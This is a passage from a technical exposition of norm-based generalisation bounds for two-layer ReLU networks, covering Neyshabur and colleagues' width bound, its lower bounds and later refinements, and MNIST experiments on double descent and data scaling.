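The squared capacities add up to $\|U-U^0\|_F^2$, the squared distance of the hidden layer from its initialisation, and the squared impacts add up to $\|V\|_F^2$. Neyshabur and colleagues used the output layer's norm rather than its distance from initialisation because the two were nearly the same in the networks they trained.

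The three-unit toy network has incoming weights $(1,-1)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ and outgoing weights $(1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(3,0)$. If its units started at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, their capacities are 1, 1 and 0 and their impacts are 1.41, 1.41 and 3. The third unit has the largest impact, but it never moved, so it adds nothing to the sum $\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j=2.83$. Multiplying the norm of the outgoing weights by the norm of the change in the incoming weights gives $3.61\times1.41=5.10$, which is larger because it includes the third unit's outgoing weights.

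### The bound for limits chosen in advance

Suppose we choose limits $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ for every unit before seeing the data and consider all networks whose impacts and capacities stay within them. Let $X$ be the matrix with the training inputs as its columns, so that $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of their squared lengths. Theorem 1 bounds the Rademacher complexity of the ramp loss over this class:

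$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal G_\gamma)\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt{2c}+2}{\gamma n}\sum_{j=1}^h\alpha_j\Big(\beta_j\|X\|_F+\|u_j^0X\|\Big).$$

A larger threshold $\gamma$ makes the ramp loss less sensitive to the scores and so lowers the complexity.

Each hidden unit contributes its impact times the sum of two terms. The first, $\beta_j\|X\|_F$, bounds how much the unit's response to the training inputs can have changed since the start of training. The second, $\|u_j^0X\|$, is the size of that response at the start. It remains even if the hidden weights don't change, because the output weights can still combine the random starting features to match random signs. For inputs of length 1, both terms are of order $\sqrt n$, so the bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

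### Why the proof goes unit by unit

Earlier proofs bounded the network's complexity one layer at a time, using only a limit on how much each layer can stretch differences between its inputs. Neyshabur and colleagues objected that this ignores the linear structure inside each layer, so they split the network into its hidden units instead.

The first step removes the loss. A margin depends on only two scores, so the ramp loss changes by at most $\sqrt2/\gamma$ times the change in the score vector. An inequality due to Maurer then replaces the loss by the scores themselves, with a separate coin $\xi_{ik}$ for each example and class, at the cost of another factor of $\sqrt2$:

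$$n\,\mathcal R_S(\mathcal G_\gamma)\le\frac2\gamma\;\mathbb E\sup_{V,U}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^c\xi_{ik}\,f(x_i)[k].$$

The second step uses the form of the network, $f(x)=\sum_jv_j[u_j\cdot x]_+$. The limits on different units are independent, so each unit can be optimised separately, and the supremum of the sum is the sum of $h$ suprema, one for each unit.

The third step treats a single unit. Its best outgoing vector points along $\sum_i\xi_i[u_j\cdot x_i]_+$, where $\xi_i$ holds the $c$ random signs of example $i$, and the unit contributes $\alpha_j$ times the length of that sum. The unit's starting response does not depend on the signs, so its share has an expected length of at most $\sqrt c\,\|u_j^0X\|$. The change in response since the start can depend on the signs, but only through weights within distance $\beta_j$ of their starting values. The ReLU does not make this class of functions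 much richer than the linear functions, and a lemma of Lei and Xie bounds its share by $\sqrt{5c}\,\beta_j\|X\|_F$.

For ten classes, these steps multiply the movement part by 14.1 and the starting part by 6.3, whereas Theorem 1 multiplies both by 10.9. The factors differ because Neyshabur et al. split by unit first, inside an induction over the training examples. One line of that induction drops absolute values from a sum over units, which is valid for one unit but not for several. Removing the loss first avoids this problem and changes only the constants.

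### The cost of not knowing the norms in advance

Theorem 1 requires the limits on the capacities and impacts to be fixed before training, but the actual values are known only afterwards. Theorem 2 removes this requirement by covering all possible values with a finite list of limits and applying Theorem 1 to each entry.

To build the list, Neyshabur and colleagues divide the total squared norm into about 16 equal pieces per hidden unit and round each unit's share up to a whole number of pieces. Every network then falls under some entry of the list, and the rounding inflates the product of the two norms by only 6%. But there are up to $e^{5h}$ ways to share out the pieces, and the bound has to hold for all of them at once. A union bound makes each entry's chance of failure correspondingly small, which replaces the usual confidence term by one of order $\sqrt{h/n}$. The result is that, with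 probability at least $1-\delta$, every two-layer ReLU network satisfies

$$L_0(f)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt c\,\|V\|_F\big(\|U-U^0\|_F\|X\|_F+\|U^0X\|_F\big)}{\gamma n}+\sqrt{\frac hn}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

With constants, the first term is

$$\frac{3\sqrt2\,(\sqrt{2c}+1)\,(\|V\|_F+1)\,\big(\|U-U^0\|_F\|X\|_F+\|U^0X\|_F+1\big)}{\gamma n},$$

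and the second is $3\sqrt{(5h+\ln(\gamma\sqrt n/\delta))/n}$. (The supplement prints $\gamma\sqrt n$ in the first denominator, but Theorem 1 leads to $\gamma n$.) For ten classes, 60,000 inputs of length 1 and $\gamma=1$, the constants in the first term come to 0.095. The product of $\|V\|_F+1$ with the sum of the distance and the starting response must therefore stay below about 10 for this term to be below 1.

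The second term is more restrictive. The table uses $n=60{,}000$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, and its last column applies a later theorem that shrinks the term.

| Width $h$ | $\sqrt{h/n}$ | The same term with constants | Replacement from Theorem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 32,768 | 0.74 | 4.96 | 0.07 |

Neyshabur and colleagues argue that the additive term is small compared with the first term at the widths they studied. Even so, both terms can be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. For a network of 32,768 units, the additive term alone is five times the highest possible error rate.

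The threshold $\gamma$ also has to be chosen before seeing the data, but Neyshabur et al. set it to the 5th percentile of the training margins in their evaluations. A strict application would need a union bound over possible thresholds, which adds only a small logarithmic term. With $\gamma$ at the 5th percentile, the margin error $\hat L_\gamma$ can be as high as 0.05, which is already about three times the 1.6% test error of the 800-unit MNIST network in LeCun's table.

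### Trading the width term away

Theorem 5 shrinks the additive term by measuring the units with a different norm. Write $\|\beta\|_p=(\sum_j\beta_j^p)^{1/p}$ for a power $p\ge2$, and likewise for $\alpha$. The theorem replaces the two layer norms by

$$h^{\frac12-\frac1p}\|\alpha\|_p\quad\text{and}\quad h^{\frac12-\frac1p}\|\beta\|_p,$$

and the additive term becomes $\sqrt{h/(e^pn)}$, up to logarithms. At $p=2$ the new norms are the old ones.

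A higher power helps because it allows much coarser rounding. If rounding multiplies the sum of the $p$-th powers by $1+\mu$, it multiplies the norm by only $(1+\mu)^{1/p}$. At $p=\ln h$ we can take $1+\mu=h$, and the norm grows only by a factor of $e$. With such coarse rounding the list has few entries, so the term for covering it no longer grows like $\sqrt h$. This reduces the additive term at 32,768 units from 4.96 to 0.07.

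In exchange, the first term is larger. Its leading constant rises from $3\sqrt2$ to $4e^2$, about sevenfold, so the product of norms in the previous example must now stay below about 1.5 instead of 10. The norms also rise unless all units have moved equally far. At $p=\ln h$, the new distance lies between $\sqrt h/e$ and $\sqrt h$ times the largest movement of any single unit. If only one of 32,768 units has moved, the new distance is 67 times the true one. Theorem 5 is therefore useful when training moves all the hidden units about equally far.

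### Why the earlier measures grow with width

Neyshabur and colleagues compared their bound with five others. The simplest counts weights and gives a gap of order $\sqrt{dh/n}$, which is 3.7 for MNIST at 1,024 units. An early bound by Bartlett and Mendelson sums the absolute values of the weights. For the output layer, this sum is $\sqrt h$ times the layer's Euclidean norm when all units contribute equally. A bound based on $\|U\|_F\|V\|_F$ comes from Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, and *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) improved its dependence on depth. This bound is weak for wide networks because $\|U\|_F$ includes the random initial weights.

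Two earlier bounds also measured how far the hidden layer's weights move from their initial values. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky uses the sum of the distances that the units move, written $\|U-U^0\|_{1,2}$ in Neyshabur et al. (2018). If 1,024 units each move 0.1, this sum is 102, while the Frobenius distance is 3.2. The PAC-Bayesian bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro uses the Frobenius distance but multiplies it by $\sqrt h$.

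The comparison below uses a network with one output and inputs of length 1. At both widths, $\|V\|_F=2$, $\|U-U^0\|_F=5$ and all units move equally far. The starting weights have variance $1/d$ with $d=784$. The entries omit constants, logarithms, the margin and the factor of $1/\sqrt n$ that would appear in a bound.

| Measure | $h=1{,}024$ | $h=32{,}768$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{dh}$, from the number of weights | 896 | 5,069 |
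| $\lVert U\rVert_F\lVert V\rVert_F$ | 65 | 362 |
| $\lVert U-U^0\rVert_{1,2}\lVert V\rVert_2$ | 320 | 1,810 |
| $\sqrt h\,\lVert U-U^0\rVert_F\lVert V\rVert_2$ | 320 | 1,810 |
| Theorem 2, movement part | 10 | 10 |
| Theorem 2, starting part $\lVert U^0\rVert_2\lVert V\rVert_F$ | 4.3 | 15 |
| Theorem 2, additive part $\sqrt h$ | 32 | 181 |

Theorem 2 has the smallest total, but in this example the total still rises with width. It can fall only if wider trained networks have smaller norms.

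On CIFAR-10, Neyshabur and colleagues found that unit capacity and unit impact both fell faster than $1/\sqrt h$ as the width $h$ grew, and theirs was the only bound that kept falling up to 32,768 units. If both fell like $h^{-0.6}$, for instance, the sum $\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j$ would halve between 1,024 and 32,768 units. So the theorem identifies quantities that control the error, but the claim that they are smaller in wider networks rests on experiments.

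### How much of the bound is unavoidable

Theorem 3 shows that the movement part cannot be much smaller for this class of networks. For one output, zero reference weights ($U^0=0$) and $h=d\le n$, there are training inputs for which

$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal F)\;\ge\;C\,\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j\,\|X\|_F}{n},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of score functions within the limits and $C$ is a constant, about $1/16$ in the proof.

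The construction uses the ReLU to prevent the units' contributions from cancelling. Suppose two units have impact $\alpha$ and incoming weights $\tfrac{\beta}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$ and $\tfrac{\beta}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$. On the input $(0,1)$, their contributions in a linear network would be $\alpha\beta/\sqrt2$ and $-\alpha\beta/\sqrt2$, which sum to zero. The ReLU sets the second contribution to zero, so the output is $\alpha\beta/\sqrt2$.

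For a network with $h$ units, Neyshabur and colleagues use a Hadamard matrix whose entries are $\pm1/\sqrt h$ and whose columns are perpendicular. The training inputs are copies of the $d$ coordinate vectors. About half the units respond to each coordinate. When the units are equal, the output is about $\alpha\beta\sqrt h/2$, while a linear network with the same weights has a root-mean-square output of $\alpha\beta$. To match a set of coin flips, the network keeps the weights on a coordinate if the flips for its copies have a positive sum and sets them to zero otherwise.

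If a class limits only the spectral norms of the two layers, its complexity can grow like $\sqrt h$ times the product of those norms. This corollary improved an earlier lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt h$. Limits on how much a network can stretch its input therefore cannot explain why wide networks generalise.

Theorem 3 has narrow conditions. The data are perpendicular inputs repeated many times, unlike handwritten digits. The reference weights are zero, so a unit's capacity is its whole norm instead of how far it moved. The condition $h=d\le n$ excludes networks with more hidden units than training examples, and for MNIST it fixes the width at 784. We can apply the theorem to any 784 units of a wider network, but if the network has 32,768 equal units, those 784 contribute only 2.4% of the sum.

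Lei and Xie's later lower bound removes most of these conditions. It holds for any training inputs, width and starting weights, as long as the permitted distance is at least the length of the smallest starting vector. Their class of networks limits only the total norms of the layers, so all of a network's movement and output weight can be in a single unit. That unit can do almost everything a linear function can, and linear functions of a given norm already have complexity of the required order.

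The scores can have high Rademacher complexity even when learning does not require many examples. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, explain this with linear predictors of norm $B$ on inputs of length 1. Bringing their Rademacher complexity below $\epsilon$ takes about $(B/\epsilon)^2$ examples, which is a million for $B/\epsilon=1{,}000$. The true lower limit on the number of examples comes from the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points on which the predictors can produce every pattern of high and low scores with a gap of $\epsilon$ on each side. For these predictors it is at most of order $d$, which is 784 for MNIST-sized inputs. The Rademacher complexity is larger because it grows with the size of the scores, which is irrelevant if the loss never exceeds 1. Theorem 3 concerns the scores, not the ramp loss, so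 it shows that this method of proof cannot give a better bound, but it does not show that wide networks need more data.

### Later bounds without the width term

Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that the additive $\sqrt h$ was an artefact of their proof. Later work confirmed this, up to logarithms.

Vardi and colleagues removed the width completely for zero reference weights. For networks with one output, $\|V\|\le b$, $\|U\|_F\le B$, inputs of length at most $b_x$ and an activation with slope at most $L$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $\epsilon$ once

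$$n\;\ge\;C\,\frac{(b\,B\,b_x\,L)^2\,(1+\ln^3 n)}{\epsilon^2}$$

for a constant $C$. The ReLU versions of this result relied on the fact that scaling a ReLU unit's input scales its output, and Vardi and colleagues needed only a bounded slope. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refined the ReLU version for any depth by using both the Frobenius and the spectral norm of each layer, and widths do not enter its bound at all.

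They also showed that, for the ReLU, limiting the spectral norm is not enough to remove the dependence on width. In high dimension, a class with spectral norm at most $B$ can have a fat-shattering dimension of order $(bBb_x)^2h/\epsilon^2$, which grows in proportion to the width. An $h\times h$ matrix with random entries $\pm1/\sqrt h$ illustrates the cause. Its spectral norm is about 2 at any width, but taking absolute values makes every entry $1/\sqrt h$ and raises the norm to $\sqrt h$, or 32 at 1,024 units. A non-smooth activation can do something similar to the hidden layer.

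For very smooth activations, a limit on the spectral norm is enough, but the resulting bound can be enormous. For example, one smoothed ReLU in their paper, at a sharpness of 10, differs from ReLU itself by at most 0.03, but its bound contains the factor $e^{400}$ when $Bb_x=2$.

How the number of examples needed depends on the input dimension $d$ is still an open question. Vardi and colleagues proved a lower bound for fixed $d$ of order $\min\{hd,\ (bBb_x/\epsilon)\sqrt d\}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For $d=784$, $h=1{,}024$ and $bBb_x/\epsilon=1{,}000$, this is 28,000, while their upper bound is of order a million. MNIST's 60,000 examples lie between the two, so these bounds do not determine whether they are enough for such a network.

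Later bounds covered networks around a non-zero initialisation, the case that Neyshabur and colleagues studied. Daniely and Granot's bound depends on the width only logarithmically, and they showed that this relies on the activation acting on each unit separately. For an activation that has bounded slope but mixes the units, they built a class of functions for which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width, up to widths exponential in $d$.

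The product $\|U^0\|_2\|V\|_F$ cannot be dropped from such bounds in general. Magen and Shamir point out that if the activation is the identity and the hidden layer stays fixed at $U^0$, freely chosen output weights of norm 1 can still produce every linear function of norm up to $\|U^0\|_2$. Learning these functions to within error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\|U^0\|_2^2/\epsilon^2$ examples.

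Lei and Xie reached a logarithmic dependence on width within the Rademacher framework. The bound in Theorem 2 is larger because its proof lists all possible divisions of the norm among the units. Lei and Xie avoid this list by factoring out the path norm, which leaves the largest correlation with the coins that any single unit achieves per unit of distance. They bound this correlation by sorting the possible movements into shells whose radii double. The maximum over $h$ units and a few shells grows only as about $\sqrt{\ln h}$.

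Their constants are explicit, so they could compute a bound below 1 for telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. The constants and logarithms in Daniely and Granot's bound are hard to track.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) criticises norm-based bounds as vacuous for over-parameterised networks and sometimes negatively correlated with the real error. Lei and Xie's digit experiment did produce a non-vacuous bound, though on an easy task with brief training. The criticism about correlation applies to norm-based measures in general. Neyshabur and colleagues' measure did move with the test error in their runs, but those runs covered a limited range of widths. The conference version of their paper, *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, restricts the claim to the range reported in the experiments and says the bound "could partly explain" the effect of width.

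### What the theorem does not claim

Theorem 2 holds for all weights simultaneously, so it applies to a network at a stationary point, an untrained network, or one whose training was stopped halfway. The proof does not use gradients. Neyshabur and colleagues leave open whether training finds networks of low complexity and how the step size and similar settings affect that complexity. They also acknowledge that the bound's numerical values are far too large. If we write the bound as $\sqrt{C/n}$, their computed $C$ is still much larger than $n$, the number of training examples.

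The theorem cannot usefully be combined with the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, which limits how far the hidden units move, because the starting part of the bound is too large. Their network has standard Gaussian starting weights, and each output weight is $\pm1/\sqrt h$. For inputs of length 1, $\|u_j^0X\|$ is about $\sqrt n$, so $\sum_j\alpha_j\|u_j^0X\|$ is about $\sqrt{hn}$. Dividing by $\gamma n$ gives $\sqrt{h/n}/\gamma$, which is enormous at the widths their theorem requires. However, their output weights stay fixed, so the starting network is a fixed function and adds no complexity. A bound designed for a fixed output layer could leave out the starting part and depend only on the movement.

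Vardi and colleagues cite theorems by others that partly answer which weights training finds when both layers are trained. Under the logistic loss, gradient methods on ReLU networks are biased towards weights with a small total squared norm, even without an explicit penalty. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network unchanged, so minimising $\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2$ amounts to minimising the product $\|U\|_F\|V\|_F$, the quantity in their bound. But this product depends on the hidden layer's distance from zero, whereas Theorem 2 uses its distance from the random initialisation, so the argument does not show that the distance in Theorem 2 becomes small.

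*The Physics of Data and Tasks* also objects that a norm-based bound requires the norms of the trained weights, which we cannot yet predict from theory. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, avoid this by limiting how large the weights can become during stochastic gradient training, so their bound can be computed before training starts. With independent test data, the bound falls like $n^{-1/2}$ regardless of dimension. Without independence, the rate is $n^{-1/(d+c)}$. For MNIST, $60{,}000^{-1/794}$ is 0.986, so 60,000 examples barely reduce the bound.

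Another option is to add the norm to the training objective. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) analyses multi-layer networks trained with a penalty on a variant of the path norm, and its results hold for any activation with bounded slope. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) bounds the error of two-layer networks that minimise the squared error plus a multiple of the path norm when the true function is smooth. The penalty controls the relevant norm, but the analysis assumes that an exact minimiser exists and applies only to that minimiser, not to the weights that gradient descent reaches in finite time.

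## How far do error curves on MNIST confirm that bound?

Experiments on MNIST confirm that the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues falls along with the test error as a two-layer network widens, but they don't confirm its value, which stays above 1 while the error is a percent or two. The bound tracks the test error less well when the number of training images changes. At the rates measured for a network with 50,000 hidden units, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error by 62% and the bound by only 17%.

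### The width sweep

Neyshabur and colleagues trained 13 networks on each of three image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. The width doubled from one network to the next, from 8 hidden units to 32,768. On MNIST the number of weights ranged from 6,352 to about 26 million, or from 0.1 to 434 per training image. They used SGD with batches of 64, momentum of 0.9 and a fixed step size (0.01 on MNIST, 0.001 on the other two sets), without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation.

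Each run stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so a network with a loss of 0.01 misclassifies at most 1.4% of its training images. Networks that reach this loss therefore fit the training data about equally well, and stopping also ends the weight growth that occurs under cross-entropy.

Neyshabur and colleagues give the MNIST curves in the supplement and describe them as similar to those on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 hidden units were enough for zero training error, and the test error kept falling well beyond that width. As the width grew, the distance between the hidden layer's weights and their random initial values fell, while the norm of the weights eventually rose. Hidden units in small networks ended almost at right angles to their initial directions, while those in the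 largest networks had barely turned. Wider networks also needed fewer epochs to reach the target loss.

The other norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose steeply with width. Above 1,024 units, the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues was also smaller than the one from counting weights. They also compared networks trained on random labels with networks trained on the true labels. Dividing the margins by their measure separated the two groups in the direction that the test errors would suggest.

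The bound follows the right trend only because its value is so large. Its additive part alone is 4.96 at 32,768 units. If the whole bound is still falling at that width, it must be above 4.96 at every smaller width. That is over 300 times the error of a network that misclassifies 1.6% of the test images. The additive part rises with width, so the total falls only while the part that depends on the norms is larger and shrinks faster than the additive part grows. A sharper proof that reduced only the norm part could make the bound rise with width.

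### Double descent on a small subset

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as a model grows, its test error can fall a second time after the rise that classical statistics predicts, a pattern known as double descent. They trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images with the squared loss. Test error peaked near the interpolation threshold, the width at which the network first fits all its training targets, and fell again beyond it.

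A count of weights predicts where the peak should be. With ten scores per image, the squared loss sets $nc$ targets, and fitting them all should take about as many weights. Including biases, a network of width $h$ has

$$(d+1)h+(h+1)c=795h+10$$

weights on MNIST, which gives these widths:

| Training images | Targets $nc$ | Width at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 126 |
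| 60,000 | 600,000 | 755 |

Belkin and colleagues observed the threshold at $nc$ in their networks, so the peak on the full training set should be near 755 hidden units.

Linear regression shows why there is a peak at all. Suppose we fit $n$ examples using $N$ independent Gaussian features, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. If $N>n$, many fits are exact and we take the one with the smallest weights. The noise then adds an average of $N/(n-N-1)$ to the squared error on new data when there are fewer features than examples, and $n/(N-n-1)$ when there are more. For $n=100$:

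| Features $N$ | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

At the threshold there is essentially one exact fit, and it needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. With more features there are many exact fits, and the smallest of them has much smaller weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that theorists can derive the whole error curve for linear regression, random features and kernel methods. For networks in which both layers train, the evidence is mainly experimental.

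Belkin and colleagues saw the same mechanism on MNIST with random features, which are two-layer networks whose hidden weights stay at their random values. With 10,000 images and 10,000 features, the fitted model did no better than guessing. With more features, the error dropped below the lowest value reached with fewer than 10,000. The norm of the fitted output weights also peaked at 10,000 features, then fell along with the error. In a smaller illustration with ten data points, raising the number of random ReLU features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the suitably scaled norm from about 695 to 159.

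The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues holds for every setting of the weights, so a peak in the test error would not contradict it. We could use such a peak to check whether the norms in the bound rise where the error rises, as the relevant norm does for random features.

### Why one sweep has a peak and the other does not

The simplest explanation for the missing peak is the spacing of the widths. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with 512 and 1,024 hidden units, but none in between. Belkin and colleagues warn that the peak spans a narrow range of sizes, and that a sweep that misses it gives the false impression that widening always helps. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that seeing the peak can require dense sampling of model sizes and particular experimental settings.

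The threshold also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the network only has to give the correct class the highest score, which takes far fewer weights than matching ten targets per image. The 32-unit network of 2014 fitted its 50,000 images with 3,520 weights, whereas the squared loss would need about 500,000, counting one weight per target. For classification on MNIST, the threshold may therefore lie at a few dozen units, where the test error is still falling quickly because the network is so small.

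Belkin and colleagues trained every network above the threshold for 6,000 epochs, while Neyshabur and colleagues stopped at a loss of 0.01. Early stopping acts as a regulariser and flattens the peak.

Belkin and colleagues also changed their training procedure at the threshold. Below it, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, reduced the step size during training and stopped once the classification error was zero. Above it, they started from fresh random weights and kept the step size fixed. This switch could produce a bump by itself, so they repeated the MNIST runs with random starts at every width. The results varied much more between runs, and the training loss no longer fell steadily with width, but the double descent was still discernible.

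Label noise probably matters too. In the regression example, the height of the peak is proportional to the noise. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a steady fall was the most common error-curve shape in its experiments, and that double descent appeared when the experimenters added noise to the training labels. MNIST has few wrong labels, which favours a steady fall. No experiment has varied all these factors separately on the full MNIST set, so their relative importance is unknown.

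Recent replications on MNIST mostly show test error falling steadily as width grows. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports results for two-layer ReLU networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units at several training-set sizes. Once the training error reached zero, the test error decreased steadily with width, as in the part of the double-descent curve beyond the interpolation threshold.

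In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images reached 100% training accuracy from a width of 32. Their test error was 10.3% at width 8, 4.6% at width 32 and 3.1% with 93 weights per image. The stated 27,562 parameters at width 32 exactly match a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, so the result supports the trend but does not test two-layer networks. The width-32 network also fit the training data with about a quarter of the 100,000 weights that the count for the squared loss predicts.

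One study is less favourable to very wide networks. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) reports large test errors for two-layer networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units trained on a subset of MNIST. It attributes these errors to hidden features that are pure noise, which is what lazy training would produce. A very wide network's performance on MNIST can thus depend on the scale of its initial weights and the training settings, and a sweep over width changes neither.

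### Sixteen times the data

A useful bound should do more than fall with width. Nagarajan and Kolter list four criteria from earlier work: the bound should be small, preferably below 1; depend on width and depth as the error does; apply to the network that SGD actually produces; and increase with the share of wrong training labels. They add a fifth, which they tested on MNIST: as the number of training examples grows, the bound should fall as fast as the error does.

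For the two-layer case they used 50,000 hidden units and computed three bounds, including that of Neyshabur and colleagues. They left out its additive term and plotted

$$\frac{\|V\|_F\big(\|U-U^0\|_F+\|U^0\|_2\big)}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The bounds were almost constant, falling at best like $n^{-0.066}$, while the test error fell like $n^{-0.35}$. At these rates, halving the error takes about 7 times as much data, compared with about 36,000 times as much for the bound.

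If the norms and the margin stayed the same, the factor $1/\sqrt n$ would cut the bound by 75%. The rest of the expression must therefore have grown by a factor of about 3.3. When networks are trained on more images, their weights move further from their initial values, and the margin doesn't grow enough to compensate.

The comparison leaves out the additive term, which falls like $n^{-0.5}$ and would make the total bound fall faster. This is harsher on the bound but also fairer, because the term is about 6 for 50,000 units and 60,000 images, and later work showed that it comes from the method of proof. If the bound improved with data mainly because of this term, the improvement would not explain anything about the trained weights.

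In deeper networks, the bounds grew with the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of depth five with 1,024 units per layer, using SGD with a step size of 0.1, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The 2018 theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues covers only two layers, so Nagarajan and Kolter computed two earlier bounds that also depend on the weights' distance from their initial values, one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and one by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro.

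| Network and batch size | Bounds | Test error | Bounds after 16 times the data | Error after 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 50,000 units | $n^{-0.066}$ | $n^{-0.35}$ | 17% lower | 62% lower |
| Depth five, batch size 1 | $n^{0.68}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ | 6.6 times higher | 70% lower |
| Depth five, batch size 32 | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.44}$ | 47% lower | 70% lower |

With a batch size of 1, the weights' distance from their initial values grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew about as fast as $n$. The bounds still grew when the width changed, like $n^{0.94}$ at 128 units per layer and like $n^{0.79}$ at 2,000.

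Changing the batch size alone could make the bounds and the test error move in opposite directions. With 16,384 training images, reducing the batch size raised the bounds about a hundredfold, while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the updates noisier, which pushes the weights further from their initial values without making the classifier worse.

They also checked several possible sources of artefact, including the choice of loss, because the weights never converge under cross-entropy. When they trained with the squared loss down to an average of 0.05, the weights' distance from initialisation still grew like $n^{0.35}$ and the product of spectral norms like $n^{0.315}$, while the squared error on the test images fell like $n^{-0.38}$.

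The standard margin threshold keeps the margin error on the training set near 1%. Raising it to the median margin puts half of the training images below the threshold, so the bound on test error is at least 50%. Even with this higher threshold, the bounds grew like $n^{0.48}$, because the median margin grew no faster than $n^{0.2}$.

A third was the choice to measure distance from the random start. If the networks that SGD finds on different data sets were close to each other, a bound could use a smaller ball around a better centre. But the distance between networks trained from the same start on two separate samples grew about as fast as the distance from the start. Training twice on the same sample in different orders gave similar growth.

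Every network on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the ends. The region of good weights that SGD reaches is therefore wide and gets wider with more data. A bound based on the size of this region gets worse as the region grows, although researchers often take wide regions as a sign of good generalisation.

Nagarajan and Kolter also considered whether the margins might be misleading. Suppose a network learns a simple boundary and then raises its score for the correct class by a large amount $\Delta$ in a tiny neighbourhood of each training image. Its predictions on new images don't change, but its training margins now exceed its test margins by $\Delta$. The usual proofs of margin bounds also limit the difference between average training and test margins, divided by $\gamma$, so the bound must be at least $\Delta/\gamma$ however much data there is. Nagarajan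 and Kolter found this effect in their networks, but it was too small to account for the growth of the bounds. This led them to suspect uniform convergence itself, the subject of their theorem.

### What a difference between two curves is worth

The standard error of a 1.5% test error on MNIST is 0.12 percentage points, which is enough to hide small improvements from one width to the next.

Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the noise, because only the images that exactly one of them gets wrong affect the difference in errors. Suppose two networks make 150 and 130 errors, 100 of them on the same images. Then the first alone is wrong on 50 images and the second alone on 30. The difference of 20 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{50+30}\approx9$, so it is a little over two standard errors. If the networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error would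 have been about 17, and the same difference would be little more than one standard error.

This covers only the choice of test images. The random initialisation and batch order also change the result, and measuring their effect takes repeated runs. Belkin and colleagues averaged five runs for their neural networks, but Neyshabur and colleagues do not mention repeating any runs in their sweep.

The noise is most troublesome at large widths. Between 8 and 128 units, the error drops by far more than the noise, but most of the norm-based bounds fall there too, so this range does little to distinguish them. The bounds differ at large widths, where that of Neyshabur and colleagues keeps falling and the others rise. MNIST errors at those widths are already so low that they have little room to fall further, and the noise makes a slight decline hard to tell from a flat curve.

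*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem on harder data, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks that differed only in width, just 328 showed a difference in test error larger than the noise.

### Why one swept variable cannot show cause

The measure $1/h$ depends on neither the data nor the trained weights. It falls with width, so it is consistent with every sweep in which wider networks do better, but it doesn't explain why they do. A sweep over width can't distinguish it from a measure that does. Width might reduce both the distance of the weights from their initial values and the test error, without the distance affecting the error.

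Rescaling the weights gives a more direct reason to doubt that the distance is the cause. Shifting scale between a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights changes the bound but leaves every score, and therefore the test error, unchanged. In the toy network, the first hidden unit contributes 1.41 to the sum $\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j$. Dividing its incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten raises this contribution to 12.8, because the unit now lies further from its start relative to its size.

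Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point about linear classifiers. Rescaling the weights after training changes a bound that depends on their norm, but it doesn't change the error. The norm in such a bound reflects the training algorithm and the data, so it can predict the error well, but only for networks produced in the same way.

### Tests on thousands of networks

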